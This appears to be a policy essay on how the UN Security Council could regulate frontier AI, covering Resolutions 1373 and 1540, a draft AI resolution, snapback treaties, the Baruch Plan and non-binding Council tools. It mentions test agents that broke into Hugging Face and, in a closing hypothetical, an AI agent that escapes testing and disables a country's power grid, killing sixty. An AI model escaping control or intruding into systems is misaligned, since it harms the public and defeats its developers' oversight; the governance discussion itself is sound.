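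Courts sometimes strike down measures that enforce Security Council sanctions. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled a freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on one of the Council's terrorism lists, because he had not had a fair chance to answer the evidence against him. The judges held that no international agreement could free the EU from respecting basic rights. An AI company on a sanctions list could bring the same kind of case.

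### From a pause to the use of force

The best precedent for pausing an AI project is probably Resolution 1696 of July 2006, in which the Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, including research. Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, at higher levels, in bombs. The Council acted under Article 40, which lets it call for provisional measures. Lawyers disagree over whether such measures always bind, but the Council expressly intended this suspension to be mandatory. It could make a similar demand of a government whose companies were training a dangerous system.

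Article 41 of the United Nations Charter allows the Security Council to order measures short of force, such as cutting trade and interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". This wording dates from 1945, but it would cover an order to disconnect a data centre. The Charter's list is not complete, and the Council has also used the article to set up criminal tribunals. Licences, export controls and inspections for AI would all fall under Article 41.

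Under Article 42 the Council can use force if it considers that measures under Article 41 "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". It could therefore authorise an attack on a data centre without trying sanctions first. The UN's founders expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal, but no state has made the necessary agreement. The Council instead authorises willing governments to act, as it did against Iraq in 1990. Force might stop a training run, but it would be much less useful against a finished system, because copies could be running in other countries.

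### Resolution 1373 on terrorism

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001. The meeting lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), which includes the resolution's full text.

The Council ordered all states to make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorism. They also had to freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven, control their borders and help one another with investigations. The resolution has no end date. The Council took three minutes to bind every state to these duties, including several rules from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had joined before the attacks.

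A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors compliance with the resolution. It asked states to report within 90 days, and every UN member sent at least one report within about two years. Since 2004 the committee has had a permanent staff, which visits countries with their consent. According to a summary published with the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1373 (2001)* (2001), few states had joined the twelve existing counter-terrorism treaties and similar texts before the resolution, and the number rose afterwards. The September 11 attacks must explain some of that increase, and the increase does not show how much less money reached terrorists.

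The resolution does not define terrorism, so each government could choose its own definition. Its binding and recommended measures mention human rights only in a paragraph about refugees. Some governments have since used counter-terrorism laws against journalists and political opponents. A duty to punish "dangerous uses of AI" would carry the same risk, particularly because members already disagree over what counts as disinformation.

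### Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction

In April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Months earlier, investigators had exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology abroad. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) contains three main orders:

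- States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use these weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use them.
- They must control the materials, equipment and technology needed for such weapons, by keeping account of them, guarding them and policing borders and exports.

The permanent members negotiated Resolution 1540 among themselves for months before the other Council members saw much of the text. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the proposal shrank from a broader plan against the spread of weapons to a code of conduct that all five could accept. The resolution's duties concern non-state actors, so no permanent member had to give up a weapon.

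A committee follows up here too, but it has little power. It enters each country's laws in a table, which the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* says is for organising assistance and is "not a tool for measuring compliance". Nine outside experts are supposed to help the committee. In March 2026 only six were in post and the committee had no chair, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States wanted the experts to work more freely, while Russia wanted them under the committee's strict direction. Any committee member can block what the experts propose.

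By August 2025, 185 states had sent the 1540 Committee a first report and eight had not. The Council only "calls upon" states to report, so those eight may not have broken a binding duty. Reporting has also slowed. The Committee found that 77 percent of the reports states sent up to 2015 had arrived by the end of 2008. Its chair told the Council that only two states sent additional information in the year before August 2025.

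A report also doesn't prove that a state has the laws it needs. In 2004, the Council ordered all states to have export controls. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven countries in the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN have passed laws on them. Part of the trouble is capacity, because a Council order doesn't give a country the chemists or the export licensing office it lacks. By August 2025, 24 states had asked the committee for help, according to the United Nations.

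The resolution has probably still done some good. Officials in 157 countries now act as contact points, and governments that want to help know which laws are missing. But the Council did not get prompt and equal compliance from all 193 states, even though nearly all of them agreed about the aim.

### Can fifteen states make law for 193?

Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed the Council's move into legislation in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, his 2002 article on Resolution 1373. He thought treaties were too slow for some dangers and supported Council legislation, provided the Council used the power prudently. Talmon's *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005) defined such legislation as imposing general and abstract duties, which apply to all states and are not tied to one crisis. Talmon accepted that the Council could legislate, but only to keep the peace and only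 as far as necessary.

*"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) names Algeria, Pakistan, India, Switzerland, Iran, Egypt, Mexico, South Korea and Nepal among the states that questioned the Council's authority to adopt Resolution 1540. Algeria and Pakistan, which were Council members, still voted for it. Britain denied that the resolution was legislation and presented it as a way to strengthen existing treaties.

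The basic objection is that a binding Council decision applies even to states that have not consented to it, whereas a state can refuse to sign a treaty. Nine votes are enough if no permanent member vetoes the decision, so fewer than 5 percent of UN members can make a rule for the rest. Any permanent member can also veto later attempts to enforce the rule against itself. Critics can also point to Article 26 of the Charter, which makes the Council responsible for plans to regulate armaments but says that the plans are "to be submitted to the Members". This wording suggests that the founders expected members to agree to the plans.

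Defenders of Council rules that bind every state answer that states consented when they joined the UN. Articles 39 and 41 do not restrict the Council to one country or one crisis, and a danger that can arise anywhere may need a rule that applies everywhere. This argument is strong for AI because if 190 countries regulated frontier developers and three did not, a company could move to one of the three, and its system could still reach computers in all the others.

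Wang thinks that the Council used its power for a purpose the Charter did not intend, but that its legislative resolutions are still binding. States have mostly treated them as binding, and even those that disliked Resolution 1540 sent the reports it called for.

A resolution on AI would be more exposed to the objection than Resolution 1373 or Resolution 1540 was. Resolution 1373 borrowed from an existing treaty. Resolution 1540 supported three widely accepted treaties, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in it the Council promised not to alter states' rights under them. No comparable treaty on frontier AI exists, so the Council's fifteen members would be writing the original rules, and Britain could not repeat its defence that the Council was only helping other agreements to work.

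Council members have also become much less willing to legislate. The Council ordered states to punish travel by foreign terrorist fighters in 2014 and to collect airline passenger data in 2017, but Wang finds that it has largely avoided legislating over the past decade. In April 2024, Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which a 1967 treaty already forbids.

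### Does Resolution 1540 already cover AI?

Several proposals start from the existing Resolution 1540. In 2023 the UAE Mission to the UN asked the Council to keep ahead of the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction. Slovenia later wanted states to pay particular attention to AI when passing laws and reporting under the resolution. Punzi (2024) discusses the resolution in connection with military AI.

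Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* considers Resolution 1540 inadequate because it does not account for intangible AI technology with both civilian and military uses. The resolution was not meant to cover such technology, but its wording could cover some of it. The "related materials" that states must control include technology that could help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government that put an AI system for designing pathogens on its control list would therefore have a good argument that the resolution already required it to guard that system.

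The United States came close to controlling exports of general-purpose AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computers can run the model. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would scrap the rule.

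Resolution 1540 would not cover an AI agent that shuts down a hospital, because no nuclear, chemical or biological weapon is involved. The Council would need a new resolution to cover such a case.

### Resolution 1540 rewritten for frontier AI

A new text could keep the structure of the old one. In this imaginary version, the Council decides that all states shall:

1. *Give attackers no help.* They must not support any non-state actor that tries to use AI to make weapons of mass destruction or to disable hospitals, power or water supplies.
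2. *Change their criminal law.* They must punish people who use AI in these ways, steal the weights of a frontier model, or deliberately release an AI agent that they cannot stop.
3. *Secure model weights.* They must make developers keep account of every copy of a frontier model's weights and protect the copies from theft.
4. *Control specialised chips.* They must license exports of the chips used to train frontier AI, identify the final user, and punish anyone who diverts them.
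5. *Report.* Within six months they must tell a committee of the Council what they have done.

The drafters would first have to define frontier AI. Lawmakers have mostly defined it by the amount of computation used in training. A California law of 2025 sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the EU presumes serious risks from 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth as much. A threshold is easy to write into a resolution, but it would soon become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. It would also miss a small model trained only on biology, which might be more useful to a terrorist than a much larger chatbot. The committee could update the definition, though it would probably need all fifteen members to agree.

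Resolution 1540's definition of "non-state actor" would be hard to apply to AI. It covers anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This works for nuclear weapons because private companies have no legitimate reason to own them. But private companies build most frontier AI, and in many countries they need no permission to do so. If the Council used the same definition in a rule about building AI, governments would have to decide which developers had lawful authority. That would amount to the licensing that Yoshua Bengio proposed to the Council in 2026, and that the United States is least likely to accept.

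### Which clauses could pass?

The table rates each clause on whether drafters could define it, outsiders could check compliance, and each permanent member would accept it. The clause in the last row would require states to make developers test for loss of control, keep a working way to shut down their systems, and report accidents. Resolution 1540 has no equivalent duty.

| Clause | Definable | Checkable | US | China | Russia | UK | France |
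|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help for attackers | Yes | Hardly, since such help is secret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal law | Mostly | Laws yes, enforcement less so | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Model weights | Yes, with a threshold | Only inside the company | Doubtful | No, if it ends open release | Doubtful | Probably | Doubtful |
| Specialised chips | Yes, by performance | Partly | Doubtful | No | No | Probably | Probably |
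| National reports | Yes | Delivery yes, accuracy no | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Duties on developers | Partly | Only inside the company | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |

The clause on weights would divide the members along unusual lines. A developer that publishes a model cannot track every copy, so the clause as written would end open release of frontier models. Chinese companies are the leading publishers of such models, and France has an open developer in Mistral. Drafters could exempt open models, but terrorists could then download them. Compliance would also be difficult to verify, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

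Chips are easier to check because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. A data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide, although a few hundred in a crate are easy to hide. UNODA reports that Japanese and Philippine officials and companies discussed AI and semiconductors at a forum in Manila in March 2026, as part of their work on export controls under Resolution 1540. Britain might support a chip clause, since its statement *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* favoured control lists for sensitive goods with civilian and military uses. But China and Russia, which already face Western restrictions on chips, would suspect the Council of endorsing those restrictions. The United States would like the aim but might not want the Council's other fourteen members discussing its control lists.

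American opposition to global governance would not necessarily extend to the clauses on criminal law and reports. In November 2025, two months after Michael Kratsios rejected centralised control of AI, the United States complained to the Council that one member was keeping the 1540 experts away from regional meetings. The United States evidently accepts having a committee review national laws, at least for weapons.

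A resolution with only the acceptable clauses might therefore pass. It would oblige countries to close gaps in their criminal law, which would help if a terrorist used AI in a country that had no suitable law to prosecute them under. It would have done nothing about the accidents of 2026, because a lawful company was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and nobody released them on purpose. The United States would veto the clause that deals with such accidents.

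### A treaty with the Council behind it

Governments could instead negotiate the rules in a treaty and leave the Council to enforce them. This would answer much of the objection about consent, since states would have accepted the duties themselves. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, which would let its executive council refer suspected violations to the Security Council.

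The International Atomic Energy Agency already works roughly this way. If its board finds that a state has broken its nuclear obligations, it reports the state to the Security Council, whose fifteen members decide how to respond and can order sanctions.

The Security Council may not act when an inspection agency reports a country to it. In 2011 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Syria over a building that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that the agency thought was very likely a reactor, but the Council took no action. An AI agency would face the same uncertainty, and its inspections would be harder because uranium leaves traces that inspectors can measure in a laboratory, while a developer can delete a model or move it abroad in hours.

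### What happened in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The Council gave inspectors their greatest powers in Iraq. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, it ordered the country to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles within fifteen days and let inspectors destroy them. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled Iraq's nuclear programme. Sanctions on Iraqi oil would continue until Iraq complied.

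The inspectors destroyed large stocks of weapons, but Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from them until 1995. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. By then Iraq had no stocks left, but it could not prove this. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Chesterman (2025) recalls that President Bush had presented the issue as a test of whether states would honour Council resolutions. The Council had not authorised the war, and Chesterman also recalls that the Secretary-General later agreed with a reporter that it was illegal.

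AI inspectors would find it even harder than the inspectors in Iraq did to prove that something no longer exists, because a copy of a model takes up little space. Iraq also accepted inspections only because it had lost a war, and no country with a leading AI developer is in that position.

North Korea shows how enforcement can weaken. The nuclear agency reported the country to the Council in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. All five permanent members supported those sanctions and repeatedly tightened them until 2017. By then, North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests. China and Russia vetoed new measures in 2022. In March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The sanctions still bind every state, but eleven countries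 now monitor them outside the UN.

In Iran's case, Council members tried to deal with the veto in advance. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the Council lifted its sanctions. If any other party to the agreement complained that Iran was breaking it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a procedure known as "snapback". A permanent member could veto that vote but could not veto the sanctions' return.

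The United States left the agreement in 2018. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback procedure in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites without the Council's authorisation. The sanctions formally returned in September because no veto could block snapback, but Russia and China denied that the three countries had been entitled to restore them. When the Council met on the sanctions committee's work in March 2026, Russia repeated that the subject was no longer on the agenda, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

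### The Baruch Plan and the veto

The problem dates from the Council's first year. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the US government's plan for controlling atomic energy to a UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would destroy its atomic bombs.

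Baruch insisted that violations be punished and that no permanent member be able to block the punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the commission. He wanted to remove the veto only for atomic violations. The Soviet Union refused. It had no bomb yet and usually lost votes at the UN, so the veto was its main protection, and the plan would have taken that away while the United States kept its weapons until the last stage. The Soviet Union proposed to ban and destroy the weapons first and leave the veto alone. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

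Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat who had overseen the report the plan drew on, thought Baruch was wrong to make so much of the veto. He reasoned that if a great power broke the agreement, the others would know they faced a grave danger, and a Security Council vote would not decide how they responded. Acheson was probably right about the great powers. Baruch's demand would have mattered more for a smaller country with a powerful protector, as North Korea has since shown.

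With AI, the most likely violators are again permanent members, or companies whose governments could veto the penalty. Formally removing the veto would require amending the Charter, and under Article 108 all five permanent members must ratify any amendment. The politics have also changed since 1946, when the country in the lead was asking for the international control it now refuses.

A snapback mechanism could prevent a permanent member that broke an AI treaty from vetoing the penalties, without amending the Charter. The Council would set the penalties in advance, such as a ban on buying chips or AI services from the violator. They would begin 30 days after inspectors confirmed a violation, unless the Council voted to stop them. The United States and China would both have to accept this first, and each might do so if it feared the other's cheating more than it valued its own freedom to cheat.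 Even then, a ban on American AI services would have to be enforced by governments whose hospitals, banks and armies use them every day.

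## What could the Council do without a binding resolution?

On 9 September 2026, two weeks before the Council's briefing on frontier AI, the NYU Center on International Cooperation published *Aware but Unwired*, its report on how the Council handles the subject. The Center thinks that members are increasingly aware of what AI means for war and peace but have few ways to act on it. It identifies five gaps:

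1. Members have no organised access to technical experts on AI risks.
2. They consider AI in some of their work on particular countries but not consistently.
3. Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI is involved in an attack.
4. Members have hardly worked out when AI would justify a finding under Article 39.
5. The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and sanctions monitoring.

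Because the permanent members do not agree on a new body, the Center proposes adapting existing ones. It recommends recurring briefings on AI, attention to AI in country files, and more use of experts to monitor violations that involve technology. It also wants members to clarify how AI relates to Article 39 of the UN Charter.

Most of this is realistic because it only requires members to change their habits. Clarifying Article 39 is harder because a government that may one day have to defend its own company after an accident has little reason to help define in advance what counts as a threat to the peace. Changing habits also won't reveal who caused an incident if a company holds the evidence.

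The options need different amounts of agreement:

| Agreement needed | Step | Past use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One presidency or a few members | Briefings, informal expert groups | Expert group on protecting civilians, since 2009 | Members considered protection more regularly when renewing missions |
| Nine votes, at least in principle | Subsidiary body under Article 29 | Inquiry on Laos, 1959 | Found no clear proof of an invasion |
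| All fifteen members | Presidential statement requesting a report | Small arms, 2001 | Recommendations, only partly carried out |
| A resolution without a veto | New tasks for missions or sanctions experts | Surveillance drones in Congo, 2013 | The mission could watch remote areas |

### What a few members can start

The informal expert group on technology that first met in November 2026 resembles one that Security Council Report had recommended in March. Its model was a group on the protection of civilians, which Britain started in 2009 without a Council text. That group meets mainly before the Council renews a peace mission's mandate. UN officials describe the dangers to civilians, and members discuss what the Council might do but do not negotiate. Germany helped launch a similar group on climate in 2020.

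A technology group could work in the same way. Before the Council renewed the mission in Congo, for example, UN staff could tell members whether militias were using cloned voices to turn people against peacekeepers. A member could then propose a sentence about this for the new mandate. But attendance is voluntary, and a permanent member that stayed away could still reject the sentence.

Members can also make promises to one another. In 2021 Ireland, Kenya and Mexico agreed to prioritize women, peace and security during their consecutive presidencies. More than twenty current and former members later endorsed the commitments, though Security Council Report describes the follow-through as uneven. A similar promise on AI could produce a yearly debate without a decision by the whole Council.

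Closed meetings may be more useful than public ones for hearing from companies. In October 2021 Kenya and a UN office brought Facebook, TikTok and Twitter to a closed Arria-formula meeting on hate speech, and the companies apparently spoke more candidly than they would have in public. An AI developer might likewise describe an accident in private that its lawyers would not let it discuss publicly.

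### Do meetings replace action?

According to a Stimson Center commentary on the September 2025 debate, the UN is trying to manage threats that emerge "at the speed of algorithms" with procedures from the age of telegrams. A harsher critic could add that meetings make the delay easier to accept, because a minister who has chaired a debate on AI can say at home that the Council is dealing with it.

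Supporters of more meetings rightly reply that governments cannot agree on a response until they agree on the facts, but meetings do not always produce that agreement. In March 2020, Estonia, Britain and the United States raised a cyberattack on Georgia under "any other business", an item at closed consultations where members can bring up almost any subject. They blamed Russia, which said there was no evidence. Russia has since argued that until investigators can reliably trace such attacks, Council discussions may only produce more unsubstantiated accusations.

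The reply is more convincing when the facts come from an independent source and members have a decision to make with them. The group on civilians meets both conditions, because UN staff brief it shortly before a mandate vote. An open debate with three-minute speeches usually meets neither condition. The General Assembly's Scientific Panel could help by briefing the new technology group regularly, although the Panel also depends partly on what companies disclose.

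### Working groups and regular reports

Article 29 allows the Council to create any subsidiary bodies it needs. The Charter lists this power under "Procedure", which suggests that nine votes are enough and no veto applies. Members tested this in 1959, when Laos accused North Vietnam of sending troops across the border. The Council, which then had eleven members, voted ten to one to have four of them investigate. The Soviet Union insisted that its "no" was a veto, but the president ruled the vote procedural. The four later reported no clear proof that regular North Vietnamese troops had crossed.

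In theory, a sponsor could use the same method to create the working group on AI that Yi Zeng proposed. But members now normally set up such groups by general agreement, and a permanent member that was outvoted could refuse to take part. The group would also need a chair, and members have struggled to agree on chairs even for existing committees.

Regular reports would be simpler to set up. In 2001 the Council used a presidential statement to ask the Secretary-General how it could deal with small arms in the conflicts on its agenda. He sent recommendations the next year, including closer contact with the General Assembly. In 2005 he reported that there was still "no structured interaction" between the two bodies and proposed a small joint committee, which members never created. Members might not act on a yearly AI report either, but it would at least give them new material to discuss.

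Security Council Report suggests bypassing the Council on cybersecurity by having the General Assembly ask the Secretary-General how the two bodies should divide the work. No permanent member could veto that request, and governments could take the same approach to AI.

### New tasks for UN experts and missions

Some resolutions mainly give instructions to the UN's own staff. Sponsors might be able to add AI to a sanctions panel's work by inserting only a few words in a renewal that the Council has to adopt anyway.

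The experts who monitor sanctions for the Council have already begun reporting on AI. The team that covers Islamic State and Al-Qaida has reported that Al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia, used AI tools to translate its messages into several languages. It also reported that Islamic State tried out AI-made documents to get past identity checks and circulated advice on using ChatGPT without being noticed. These findings are more specific than most of what ministers have told the Council about terrorists and AI. The Council has not yet adopted sanctions measures aimed at such uses.

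In March 2021 a panel on Libya reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down retreating fighters the year before. It did not establish how involved a human operator was in each attack. An explicit instruction to examine AI would give future panels a reason to recruit someone who could investigate this. But a permanent member can end a panel whose findings it dislikes, as Russia did with the one on North Korea.

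For peace missions, the best precedent is in Congo. In January 2013 Council members took note of the Secretariat's plan to use unarmed surveillance drones there, and in March they added the drones to the mission's mandate to watch for weapons and fighters crossing the eastern border. Drones let missions observe places too remote or dangerous for patrols, but people still have to act on the images.

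Peacekeeping missions don't always need the Council's instructions to use AI. The mission in Cyprus is building an agent to search its historical records, and the mission in the Central African Republic is developing one for analysis. A mandate matters more when missions use AI to monitor the population, because China wants them to consult the host country before using surveillance technology.

### Investigations under Article 34

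Article 34 lets the Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to "international friction", to find out whether it is likely to endanger peace. It does not have to find a threat to the peace first. An AI accident that two governments blamed on each other would easily qualify.

The Council's best-known use of its power to investigate came in December 1946, when it unanimously sent a commission to examine fighting on Greece's northern border. Most of the commission's members concluded that Yugoslavia, Albania and Bulgaria had supported guerrillas in Greece, but the Soviet Union disagreed and vetoed the proposals that followed. The Council then dropped the subject so that the General Assembly could take it over. The case shows that the permanent members can all support an investigation and still fail to agree on how to respond to its findings.

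The Council often does not agree to an inquiry. After explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea in 2022, Russia proposed an international inquiry. Only Russia, China and Brazil voted for it in March 2023, and the other twelve members abstained. Several pointed out that Denmark, Germany and Sweden were already investigating. After an AI accident, the developer's government could make the same argument.

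Governments could agree on a procedure for investigating AI accidents before one happens. Since 1987 the Secretary-General has been able to investigate reports of chemical or biological attacks at any UN member's request, without a new Council vote. His inspectors used this mechanism in Syria in 2013 and confirmed an attack near Damascus with rockets containing the nerve agent sarin, but they had no mandate to identify the attacker. The General Assembly could set up something similar for AI accidents, but investigators would still need the consent of the country where the developer keeps its records.

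### The Secretary-General's alarm

Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter that in his opinion "may threaten" peace. This standard is lower than Article 39's, so it suits a danger that experts expect but that has not yet caused harm. When the Secretary-General raises a matter this way, the Council's rules require its president to call a meeting.

In July 1960 Dag Hammarskjöld used Article 99 of the UN Charter over the crisis in newly independent Congo. The Council met that evening, and UN troops began arriving within days. Guterres first formally invoked it in December 2023, over Gaza. Two days later thirteen members voted for a ceasefire resolution, but the United States vetoed it. A Secretary-General can use the article to make members listen, but the outcome in both cases depended on what the permanent members wanted.

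Guterres's successor will inherit the power under Article 99 to bring threats to international peace and security to the Council's attention. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of successor critical. A new Secretary-General who hoped for a second term would have reason to hesitate before using Article 99 against an American or Chinese company, since either government could veto the reappointment. A quieter option is to have officials brief members under "any other business", as they did in October 2023 on the difficult withdrawal of peacekeepers from Mali.

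### Article 26 and weapons

Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, so that countries spend as little as possible of the world's resources on weapons. A committee of the permanent members' military chiefs is supposed to help.

The Council has never produced such a plan. It created a commission on conventional weapons in 1947, but the Cold War stalled the work and the Council dissolved the commission in 1952. Costa Rica revived the subject for a debate in November 2008, which ended with only a presidential statement.

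The article gives the Council a clear reason to propose rules for autonomous weapons and targeting software. It also weakens the objection that fifteen states would be legislating for everyone, because UN members could reject the proposed rules. It fits frontier AI less well, because a general-purpose model is not an armament just because an army can use it. The military chiefs who would help write the rules also command several of the forces most likely to want autonomous weapons.

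### After a veto

In 1950, when Soviet vetoes were blocking action on the Korean War, the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. It lets the Assembly meet within 24 hours if a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Any nine Council members or a majority of the UN's members can call the session, and the permanent members can't veto the call.

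The Assembly can then recommend joint measures, which governments are free to ignore. Under the 1950 resolution, it may recommend armed force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, so a dangerous training run would not qualify.

The results of General Assembly action have depended on whether the states concerned complied. After Britain and France vetoed Security Council action during the Suez crisis of 1956, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew under heavy American pressure. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not comply.

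Since April 2022 the General Assembly has also had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same situation. It invites the permanent member that cast the veto to speak first. Liechtenstein led the effort to create this rule. The rule makes a veto politically harder, but it doesn't require the member to explain its vote or the debate to produce an outcome. It also doesn't cover a hidden veto, in which the threat of a veto keeps a draft from reaching a vote, and this is the more likely obstacle to a text on AI.

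The Assembly can be more useful when it collects evidence. In December 2016, after several Russian vetoes on Syria, it created a body to gather and preserve evidence of serious crimes there. That body cannot try anyone, but it has helped prosecutors in national courts.

### A blackout in Norland

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. The agent escapes and gets into the electricity grid of Norland, an imaginary country without a seat on the Council. A third of Norland loses power for four days, and sixty people die. The intrusion passed through a server in Sudland, a neighbour with which Norland has a border dispute. Norland's generals suspect an attack and move troops to the border.

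*Day 2.* Norland contacts Sudland through a UN directory of officials who handle computer incidents (121 states had named at least one by January 2026). Sudland denies everything. Norland writes to the Council's president and persuades an elected member to request a meeting.

On day 4, the Council meets in public. It could plausibly meet this quickly when people have died or soldiers are involved. It met two days after the second wave of exploding pagers and other devices in Lebanon in September 2024, and two days after Russian drones reportedly entered Polish airspace in September 2025. Members urge restraint. Russia recommends the directory, as it did to Lebanon. Norland accuses Sudland, but nobody in the room has the records needed to settle the matter.

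*Day 6.* The company recognises its agent from technical details that Norland has published. It tells the American government, which tells Norland. With the fast reporting that Sam Altman proposed to the Council, this might have happened on the first day. The troops pull back. The Council may have helped by delaying an attack, since a government that has just asked it for help looks bad if it attacks before the meeting.

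In week 2, all fifteen members agree on a press statement. They offer condolences and welcome the contacts between the governments, but do not name the company.

In week 4, Norland still wants to know why the agent escaped. France and two elected members draft a resolution for an inquiry under Article 34. American diplomats reply that US authorities are investigating. Norland argues that the United States must abstain from the vote because it is a party to the dispute, but the United States calls the blackout a "situation" and says the abstention rule doesn't apply. The sponsors probably drop the resolution.

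If they insist on a vote, the United States vetoes the draft and the Assembly then holds a debate. A majority there might ask the Scientific Panel to study the blackout, using whatever information the company chose to provide. Norland could also raise the case in the Assembly's permanent forum on cybersecurity. When that forum began work in 2026, Russia opened by complaining about how UN officials had handled the choice of its chair, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

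The families of the dead might sue the company in California. They would probably learn more there than Norland did in New York, because an American court can order the company to hand over its records.
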